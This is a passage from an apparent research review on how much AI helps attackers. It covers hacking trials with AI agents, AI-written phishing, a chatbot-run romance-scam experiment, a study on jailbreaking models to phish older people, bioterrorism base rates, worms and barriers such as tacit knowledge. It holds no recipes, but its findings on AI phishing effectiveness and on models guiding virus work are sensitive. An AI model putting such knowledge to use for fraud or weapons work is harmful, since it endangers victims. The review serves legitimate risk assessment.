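| Participants who acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is far too consistent to be chance. Individual skill still mattered, since the highest score (158) went to someone without AI, while the best in the AI group was 135. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone. It scored 76, above the average for either group, but never reached the internal network. This was apparently a single run, so it is weak evidence that a person working with AI can do things the AI can't do alone. The AI group's actions outside the permitted targets would worry a legitimate tester. Criminals don't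 have permission in the first place, but carelessly probing extra machines could get them detected.

Yu and colleagues used experienced people, a newer model and an agent that could run commands, while RAND used less skilled people and chatbots, so we can't tell from comparing the two trials which difference mattered most. RAND's follow-up suggests the agent and newer models mattered a great deal. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

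Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. That is a reasonable inference, but no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise when the agent was stuck. In one case, a model also used progress that an earlier model had left on the target system, which saved time and money.

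Other evidence on who benefits is weaker. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Experienced teams with AI agents outperformed similar teams without them, but less skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial found the opposite pattern. The contest had 120 teams with AI and 958 without, and nothing suggests that the organisers assigned AI at random, so the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single beginner, one of its two authors. The study can suggest how AI helps a learner, but it can't measure an effect.

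### Do these tests measure risk?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that hacking benchmarks cover only part of a risk assessment, which normally requires identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and informs part of the frequency estimate by testing whether the model is reliable enough to be worth using. Whether attackers adopt the model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

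Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, support the argument by pointing to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an AI system misreads them. Researchers have written thousands of papers on these images since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no documented case of criminals using the sophisticated versions to cause harm. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

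Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study concerns attackers who use a chatbot as a technical assistant. They wrote 100 neutrally worded questions based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and put them to three models of the time. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate, reasoning that a chatbot sped up known techniques somewhat but didn't cut costs sharply or enable complete beginners to carry out a whole attack. They did not quantify these factors, so another analyst could reach a different rating from the same evidence.

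Much of the reasoning behind "moderate" is now out of date. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents often needed custom software and "immense skill to build", but RAND's follow-up used a product that anyone can install. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote that a much more accurate, freely downloadable model with no safety training might change their view. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by only four to seven months, and that users can often remove such models' safety training. Cost has changed as well. A full-length attempt at AISI's corporate range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

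Lukošiūtė and Swanda's central argument still holds. Solving a set of prepared challenges for $20 removes one obstacle, but the number of people who will use that ability against real companies remains unknown. The main objection, which they discuss, is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing serves as an early warning. The past two years support that objection, because AISI's tests tracked AI's improvement from completing a few steps of an attack to completing a whole one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and need some way to set priorities.

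### Phishing experiments

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or hand over information. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, has led several experiments in which volunteers received phishing emails without knowing it. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails designed by people using expert rules did much better than emails from GPT alone. A year later the gap had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups of about 25. The table gives the share of each group that clicked the link, with the 2023 results shown as ranges.

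| Type of email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human guidance or editing | 43–81% | 56% |

In the 2024 experiment, an AI agent searched the web to build a profile of each person's work and interests, then used it to write a personalized email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The human experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group. The experiment shows that the AI emails had a large advantage over the generic email, but it can't show that AI and experts are exactly equal, because with groups this small, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

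How much AI helps depends on what it is compared with. People were 4.5 times as likely to click on an AI-written email as on the generic one, but just as likely to click on the experts' email. AI would therefore help a skilled fraudster mainly by saving labor. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand, whereas the AI did both for about four cents. The experts' single email suited a group of students and academics but probably wouldn't work on a more varied population, while the AI can write a new one for every recipient.

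A later study by Heiding and co-authors, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. 11% fell for them, close to the 12% for the generic email in the 2024 study. The two studies used different emails and recruited different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether older people are harder to fool. The 11% covers only AI-written emails, so it doesn't measure uplift.

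### A week-long romance scam experiment

Romance scams take longer because the fraudster builds a relationship over weeks or months before persuading the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 22 people, mostly university graduates. Each participant texted two partners for seven days. One was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants believed both were human. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added delays and typing errors to make it more convincing.

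On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human's. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI (P = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. Several described the AI as a good listener, and one called the contact "almost addictive".

The comparison has some weaknesses. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that many have a desperate motive because criminal gangs hold them in forced labour. An AI that beats a briefly trained recruit might do no better than an experienced fraudster. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people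 may have found the productivity tool more useful. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say had nothing to do with the study.

### From clicks to losses

To estimate losses from a click rate, an analyst also needs to know how many messages reach an inbox, how many of the people who click go on to pay, and how much they pay. Suppose 2,000 generic emails reach their targets, 12% of the recipients click, and one clicker in 40 pays. That produces 240 clicks and 6 victims. A better email raises the click rate to 54%, or 1,080 clicks. If the same share of clickers pays, there will be 27 victims. But the 840 extra clickers would have ignored the cruder email, so they may be more cautious in general. If only one in 100 of them pays, the total is about 14 victims, which is 2.4 times as many as before, from 4.5 times as many clicks.

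Some fraudsters may even prefer a low click rate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply. The argument makes sense when the scammer has to spend time on every reply. It is weaker if an AI can handle the replies cheaply, and it doesn't apply when a single employee's password is enough to get into a company's network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also note that phishing reports to the FBI didn't rise notably in the year after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that writing the email may never have been the bottleneck.

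Spam filters are another obstacle that the 2024 phishing experiment largely avoided. Heiding and colleagues toned down the generic email until every email program they tested accepted it, and they sent messages in small batches so that filters wouldn't block them. AI can also improve the filters. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter that good protected every inbox, fewer than 3 phishing emails in 100 would arrive, and a fraudster would have to send far more of them. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that sample is too small to show how much ordinary mail such a filter would block.

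The volunteers were also probably more likely to click than ordinary targets, because they had signed up for a study, knew they would receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their field of work. But 41 of the 101 showed no sign of activity within a week, and some of them may never have seen the email. So the click rate among people who read it could have been higher than the published figures.

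No one in these experiments was asked for money, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than transferring savings. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, the stages an AI could most easily take over. Senior staff handled the final stage, in which the victim pays, and the interviewees considered it too important to leave to a machine. They also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, though the price of AI has fallen since. If gangs automated the earlier stages, losses would grow only as fast as senior staff could handle the extra victims.

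## How many people attempt attacks: the historical record

Analysts use past attempts to estimate how many attackers there are and how often each one tries. Biological attempts are scarce, and one report's estimates of how often people try to start an epidemic differ by a factor of 30. The record of computer worms is fuller, and lone hackers released many of them when it was easy. Nearly all of this evidence predates capable AI models, so anyone using it must also judge whether more people would try if attacks became easier.

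### Building a base rate

To estimate how often something rare happens, an analyst starts with a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to serve as a guide. The analyst counts those events and divides by the number of person-years, which is the number of people who might have been responsible multiplied by the number of years. The analyst then corrects for events missing from the count.

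Righetti's report for GovAI uses plots to assassinate a US president as a reference class for attempts to start an epidemic. Wikipedia lists 32 such plots since the Second World War. The US adult population averaged about 175 million over those nearly 80 years, which makes about 14 billion person-years. That is roughly one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million.

Every step involves judgement. Past biological plots resemble a future biological attack more closely than assassination plots do, but there are far fewer of them. The choice of population also matters, because the rate at which biologists with doctorates attempt attacks may not apply to the novices in a laboratory trial. The attacker profiles that Zhang recommends for model tests would therefore also help researchers decide whom to count.

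### Recorded biological attacks

The main public count comes from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. Its Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by people outside governments. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those involved a biological agent, fewer than one a year. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, a poison that living things produce and that cannot spread from person to person.

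START's researchers used only public sources and looked for ideological motives. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014) explained that an earlier version of the database left out incidents with criminal or personal motives. This gap is serious because Binder finds that the rare sophisticated attempts to obtain or use biological agents were crimes involving insiders. START has since built a separate prototype database of criminal cases.

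*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) collects more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century in which someone used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. The 2001 revision lists 54 alleged terrorist cases, of which Carus could substantiate 27, and 82 criminal cases, of which 56 are confirmed. In another 113 cases, mostly anthrax hoaxes, the type of perpetrator is unclear. The century's total could therefore be anywhere from 27 to more than 270, depending on whether hoaxes, crimes and unproven allegations count.

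Carus warns that the list is incomplete. Almost all bioterrorists tried to hide their use of an agent, often because the attack would work only if the outbreak seemed natural. In 1984 a religious group, the Rajneeshees, contaminated restaurant salad bars in the United States, but the first official account did not appear until 1997. Carus also found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the ability. If so, attacks have been few partly because they are difficult, and AI might make them easier.

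### From cases to a rate of intent

Righetti tries to estimate how many people in a given year would spend at least a month of serious effort trying to make a virus that could cause an epidemic. This is a much stricter criterion than telling a pollster that a pandemic would be good.

The most direct estimate uses START's database, where Righetti found 48 cases of individuals pursuing a biological agent between 1993 and 2024. All but 13 involved toxins. Where the person's education is known, at least half had been to university, so Righetti counts half of the 13 cases, or 6.5. Dividing that by about 21 million science graduates over 30 years gives 0.01 attempts per million person-years. This figure includes some people who would not have wanted to cause an epidemic and omits attempts that never became public. Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out.

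A second count, by Rose Hadshar, covers organisations since 1970 that might have pursued a pandemic agent if the biology had been feasible. It yields about 2.5 cases, or 0.002 per million person-years. The only strong candidate is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical and biological attacks in the 1990s. Righetti's definition of a lone attacker excludes Aum because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

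The table compares the main reference classes.

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | Direct estimate |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | Direct estimate |
| Public mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 0.015 | Ceiling |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 0.3 | Ceiling |
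| Extreme beliefs and how often believers turn violent | 0.00002–0.01 | Floor |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 1–100 for biology PhDs, 0.01–100 for science graduates | Ceiling |

The belief-based estimate begins with about 450,000 Americans who might endorse ideas that could justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity. Righetti infers this number largely from online forum sizes and internet searches, which include an unknown number of people who are joking. Righetti then assumes that 2% to 8% of the 450,000 hold an extreme version of the belief. Data on jihadist, far-right and environmental offences suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists acts on such a belief each year. Finally, Righetti assumes that 10% to 50% of those acts would be attempts to start a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million American adults. Righetti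 treats this result as a floor because the method leaves out attackers with no ideology.

The survey asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) what share of each group would make such an attempt in 2026. Some answers implied that one person in a thousand would. Righetti suspects some respondents misread the question. Even one in 10,000 would mean that 15 of the world's roughly 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates try to make an epidemic weapon every year.

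Righetti's final rates give more weight to the reference classes than to the survey. The last column below shows each rate multiplied by the size of the group.

| Group | People with enough money to try | Attempts per million person-years (90% credible interval) | Implied attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.05 |
| Other science graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 |
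| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 |

Biologists have the highest rate because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to succeed at it. One precedent is Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

The rates for the two lower-skilled groups are probably too high. The 0.1 figure for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. The main text divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million, which matches the population data. The final rate for science graduates, 0.03, is the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. Replacing 0.1 with 0.0025 would lower it to 0.005. The appendix's overall estimate is lower still, at one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million. That is a thirtieth of the rate in the main model and below its credible interval.

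The rates also fit poorly with other evidence. Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, yet 0.03 is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the table. The comparison is loose, because the shootings were completed attacks and 0.03 is a rate of attempts, most of which would fail. But the rates imply a total of more than 2.5 attempts a year, or about 80 over three decades, and START's database has only 13 cases of individuals pursuing any biological agent other than a toxin. Smaller populations in the past explain some of the gap, but if the rates are right, most attempts must still have escaped public notice.

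### How many attempts go unrecorded?

Ricin, a plant toxin, gives some idea of how large the under-reporting could be. Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists interviewed for the report felt strongly that the true rate of intent was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high.

Different definitions may explain part of the difference, because a person can intend to use ricin without ever causing an incident. Police may also stop plots without publicizing them, and US state and local forces have no general duty to report foiled ideological crimes to federal authorities. The specialists may know of such cases, but outsiders can't check their figure.

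A thirtyfold correction would raise the appendix's 0.001 to the main model's 0.03, but there is no evidence that the same correction applies to viruses. Making a virus takes longer and requires more equipment than a crude ricin plot, so police may have more chances to discover it. However, someone who gives up after a month of failed experiments may leave no trace. Government agencies with access to secret case files could reduce this uncertainty more easily than academic researchers could.

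### Computer worms and the people who released them

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Their list comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who included worms that hit a significant number of companies and had a public damage estimate above $800 million. Halstead and Righetti distrust many of the damage figures but accept the trend, partly because many of the worms clearly infected huge numbers of machines.

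| Attacker | Major worms | Years | Worms that damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | 3 | 1999–2004 | 1 |
| Probably a lone hacker | 5 | 2001–2004 | 1 |
| Unknown | 4 | 2001–2003 | 0 |
| Organised group | 3 | 2003–2008 | 0 |
| State | 2 | 2017 | 2 |

Early worms took little work to make. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks. About a quarter of the attackers on the list clearly wanted money, while others seem to have wanted to cause destruction or show off their skill. The motives behind roughly 30% of the worms are unknown.

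Lone hackers disappear from the list of major worms after 2004, around the time Microsoft improved its email filters and turned on automatic updates. The share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti conclude that such hackers still wanted to release major worms but no longer could. That is plausible, but the list includes only worms that spread widely, so we can't tell from it how many people kept trying and failed.

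Halstead and Righetti then estimate the chance that at least one attacker of each type would release a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. For hobbyist hackers, they put it at 99%. Their survey suggests there are about a million hobbyists, so even a tiny willing minority would be enough. They also count four to nine destructive worms by lone hackers between 1998 and 2005, or about one a year. Among a million people, that is one per million person-years, about 30 times Righetti's rate for science graduates trying to make an epidemic virus. A large difference is unsurprising, because a worm takes less work and its author need not want to kill anyone.

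The 99% figure may still be too high, because only two of the eight worms definitely or probably written by lone hackers damaged data. Most of the others clogged networks or disabled security software, and the people who wrote them may not have been willing to wipe millions of hard drives. The figure also doesn't show whether there would be one attack a year or fifty. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that modeling the number of attackers separately might have been better.

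The events of 2017 are also evidence against near-certain willingness. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. By the end of June, North Korea had used them in the WannaCry worm and Russia in NotPetya. Anyone could have obtained the tools, yet no lone hacker released a worm that made the list. Halstead and Righetti argue that building such tools is far harder than the rest of the work. If so, the leak should have made many hackers capable of releasing a major worm. But lone hackers may have been slower than states, or the remaining work may be harder than it looks.

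Organised groups and states have more to lose. A criminal group's Conficker worm infected about 10 million systems in 2008, but it drew so much attention that the group never used it for a major attack. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in a targeted attack. Halstead and Righetti therefore put the chance of a willing attacker at 3% to 4% for organised groups and for states. Survey respondents gave higher estimates, especially for a team of ten experienced hackers, where the median was 60% among experts and 90% among superforecasters. Only four experts answered that part of the survey, so their median is unreliable.

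### Would more people try if attacks became easier?

Several of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that intent stays fixed as ability grows, which is the simplest assumption to make when using a historical rate. A person who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than one who expects three months and a 20% chance. The motivating effect that RAND's researchers suspected in their hacking trial supports the same view, but the participants were volunteers in an experiment, so the trial provides little evidence about the decision to commit a crime.

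Righetti allows modestly for this effect. In the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the rate of intent doubles for everyone except biologists with doctorates, whose rate stays the same. The right adjustment depends on why the biologists' rate was ten times the science graduates' before the adjustment. If the reason is mainly the biologists' ability, AI that gave graduates similar skills could much more than double their rate. If the reason is that biologists are more familiar with dangerous viruses, better tools might change the graduates' rate very little. No available data distinguish between the two explanations.

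Halstead and Righetti instead ask who would attack if they were able to. Their estimates of willingness already assume the ability, so they keep these estimates fixed when AI improves. Past attempts are an incomplete guide to this willingness, since counts of them omit people who never tried because they had no hope of success.

Intent also changes for reasons unrelated to ability. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half of them involved people inspired by a group but not directly connected to it. Binder found similar surges in chemical and biological attacks by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Outside such surges, recorded events have trended downward since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten of any kind.

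These waves make a long-run average a poor forecast for any particular year. Many of the 593 events also came from the same few groups, so they provide less information than 593 independent events would. In 1998, for example, Chinese authorities attributed 22 events to a single group. A widely reported biological attack could set off a wave of imitators, as some studies suggest happens with suicides and public shootings. But COVID-19, the most obvious recent test, does not seem to have increased interest in biological weapons at the Islamic State or al-Qaeda, though lone attackers may respond differently.

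The best argument for expecting few extra attempts is that most violent people have simpler options. Terrorists often want attention for a cause, and bombs or assassinations get it faster and with less effort. A contagious disease could also kill an attacker's own supporters, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Al-Qaeda's leaders were initially sceptical even of the September 11 plot because of its scale and complexity. Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed to make biological agents, then turned to the nerve gas sarin.

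This argument is weaker for people who want to kill indiscriminately or are drawn to a weapon because it is new. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that Aum and the American mail bomber Ted Kaczynski (the Unabomber) might have pursued viruses with access to modern biology. Such people are rare, but a lone attacker doesn't need anyone else's approval. Researchers also know little about how attackers choose between weapons, and Binder recommends studying why some pick chemical or biological agents over conventional ones. The answer would help predict AI's effect on attempts, because a model that makes viruses easier to produce may also make simpler weapons easier to produce.

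## What stops attackers besides missing information

Someone who wants to carry out an attack and knows how it works can still fail because they lack practical skill, materials, patience, secrecy or a way to collect the money. In biology, the evidence on these obstacles comes mainly from past failures and expert judgement. In hacking, a 2017 leak of stolen tools provided something close to an experiment. Research on fraud suggests that criminals often find it harder to move money than to deceive victims.

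### When one obstacle falls and when several do

In the burglary example, half of the amateurs get through the lock, but the alarm and the dog stop nearly all of those who do. A kit that opens every lock therefore raises the success rate only from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. If burglars also had a gadget that gave them a 50% chance of getting past the alarm and the dog, the kit would raise the success rate from 25 in 100 to 50 in 100, adding 25 successful burglaries per 100 attempts instead of 1.

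Many of the experts interviewed for Righetti's GovAI report compared the obstacles bioterrorists face to slices of Swiss cheese. They thought that each obstacle stops some attempts today but not all, and that removing one would not make success certain. Testing each obstacle separately can therefore give a false sense of security. If AI doubled the success rate at each of four obstacles, each result might look modest, but the overall rate would rise sixteenfold.

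Multiplying the success rates of successive steps works only if each rate describes the people who reach that step. Someone who has completed difficult laboratory work is probably more capable or determined than average, so the general population's success rate would underestimate their chance of success at the next step. AI could weaken this pattern, because people who pass the laboratory step only with a model's help may do worse afterwards than those who pass without it.

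### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that had money and scientists but could not make a working biological weapon. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, it had tens of thousands of followers, recruited some of Japan's most talented graduates and could draw on hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, South Africa's biological weapons programme cost an estimated $30 million and Iraq's $80 million.

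*Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), gives the most detailed account. It draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Non-sterile conditions may have ruined the botulinum toxin the cult tried to make, and its attempts to spray the toxin failed, as did its work on anthrax. CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the research, describes a member who fell into a vat of botulinum toxin and nearly drowned.

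Aum had more success with the nerve agent sarin, partly because it could buy the equipment and materials on the open market. Its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes that deadly bioterrorism may be much harder than people often assume. It treats obtaining a dangerous strain and spreading it as separate major obstacles.

Aum's failures are strong evidence that money and scientific degrees are not enough, but they come from a single case in the early 1990s. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed the contamination, so better information could have prevented some of the failures. Aum also kept trying after repeated mistakes, which most attackers probably would not do.

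### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a lack of it has stopped more programmes than a lack of technology. One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive instructions from the Russian institute that designed the weapon, yet needed five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of testing.

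Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says some of this knowledge is unconscious, so an expert may not realise which habits make an experiment work. Some is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Secrecy makes both kinds harder to build up, because covert programmes tend to organise work in ways that hinder learning. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the threat of an inspection or police activity could also make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks.

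After reviewing the published AI studies, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) also argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that information is usually an early step, and that an attacker still needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They found no study that linked better information to success at later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Their conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk was based on models from 2024 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's models. Their argument for studying the whole chain of steps does not depend on how capable the models are.

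In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist without scientific training who used information from the internet to make the explosive for a bomb attack in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post on the paper, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They break technical projects into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that AI can describe these in words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that they gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, but did not test whether a beginner could follow it.

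The best reply to Brent and McKelvey is that Breivik is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. People who tried to teach themselves and gave up rarely leave such detailed records. Biological agents are also sensitive to handling, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that contamination sometimes defeated even the American and Soviet programmes. An attacker would still have to adapt correct instructions from an AI to local equipment and conditions. In the Active Site trial, the closest experimental test, AI did not significantly improve novices' completion of the core laboratory tasks. The trial's results appeared after Brent and McKelvey's final version.

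Brent and McKelvey's side also has a good reply. The Soviet examples involve large organisations mass-producing weapons decades ago, which is very different from one person working on a small scale. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought novices could learn quickly, and Righetti notes that methods have become simpler since the 1980s and 1990s, when many of the standard examples took place. Some supposedly tacit knowledge has also turned out to be available to AI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test that includes questions meant to be answerable only by people who have tried a procedure themselves. Every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD biologist at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

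A multiple-choice test can cover only knowledge that somebody managed to write down, so part of this dispute is about how to define tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey treat it as a set of skills that AI could put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this definition leaves out the kinds that matter most. Righetti's interviewees disagreed widely about how often a lack of tacit knowledge stops people in practice. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed using online resources.

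For complete beginners, the laboratory evidence supports the sceptics, although it comes from mid-2025 models and an eight-week trial. Automation could change that by letting beginners do the work without learning the manual skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model, and another system in which AI-controlled robot arms grew cells about as well as people did. Attackers would still need access to such machines, so the obstacle would be equipment instead of skill.

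### How long attackers keep trying

Many skills can be learned with enough time, so an attacker's chance of success depends partly on how soon they give up. Righetti estimates how many attackers would continue after a first month of serious effort. The table compares these estimates with two of the sources behind them.

| Time spent | Righetti's estimate (90% credible interval) | Past terrorist and criminal plots | Survey of experts and superforecasters |
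|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20–60%) | 46–58% | about 35% |
| 6 months | 16% (7–40%) | 37–64% | about 15% |
| 12 months | 8% (2–30%) | 5–45% | about 5% |
| 24 months | 4% (1–20%) | 5–25% | about 1% |

Righetti estimates that the share of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so it is roughly one divided by the number of months. The figures from past plots are mostly higher. They depend on Rose Hadshar's reading of public reports, and a plot dropped after five weeks is less likely to become public than one that lasts a year. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The estimate assumes that biologists and novices are equally persistent, although biologists may keep going longer because they expect to succeed.

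Most of the people who might eventually have learned enough give up early. The median survey respondent put a science graduate's chance of making a virus in a laboratory at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these figures with the persistence estimates, Righetti calculates that people who continue for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes, though only 8% of those who start last that long. Righetti concludes that AI would need to help novices substantially within three to six months to have a large effect.

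But speed could matter even if nobody became more patient. If AI cut the time needed from twelve months to six, the share of people who last long enough would double from 8% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers may deter attackers more than refusals do, because they make people more confident while leading them to approaches that fail. AI might also encourage people to continue, a possibility that Righetti mentions but leaves out of the model.

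### Materials, secrecy and delivery

Someone who could make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory would still have to obtain materials, set up a sterile workspace, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti calls the chance of managing all this the operational success rate. Many of the experts interviewed considered these tasks much easier than the laboratory work, but they stressed that lone attackers are often incompetent. No direct data exist on this rate, so Righetti looks at other crimes and attempts for comparison.

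| Evidence | Success rate | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who sought a biological agent and obtained one | 10 of 48 (21%) | Direct estimate |
| Four difficult tasks with a 30% failure rate each | about 25% | Direct estimate |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons who acquired them | 8 of 14 (57%) | Upper limit |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 (78%) | Upper limit |
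| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone | 25% in Europe, 11% in the US | Lower limit |
| Plots against US presidents that at least injured the target | 2 of 32 (6%) | Lower limit |

None of these is a close match. Thieves who plan a sophisticated heist are better organised than most lone attackers, and a president has far more protection than an ordinary target. The counts of people who obtained biological agents are probably too high, because failed attempts are less likely to be recorded. They also mostly concern toxins, not viruses.

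Righetti settles on 65% for biologists with doctorates (90% credible interval 40% to 100%), partly because they have more plausible reasons for their purchases. For everyone else, Righetti starts with about 20% for novices in general and raises it to 50% for those capable enough to have completed the laboratory work, but uses 26% in the results table (interval 10% to 70%). Using 50% instead would nearly double the estimated number of less-trained people who could get through both stages.

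A study that Righetti cites found that lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. The lone attackers may have done little during much of that time, but someone working alone does have fewer people who could give the plan away. They also have nobody to supply the skills they lack, which is the weakness that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises.

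### Where hackers spend their effort

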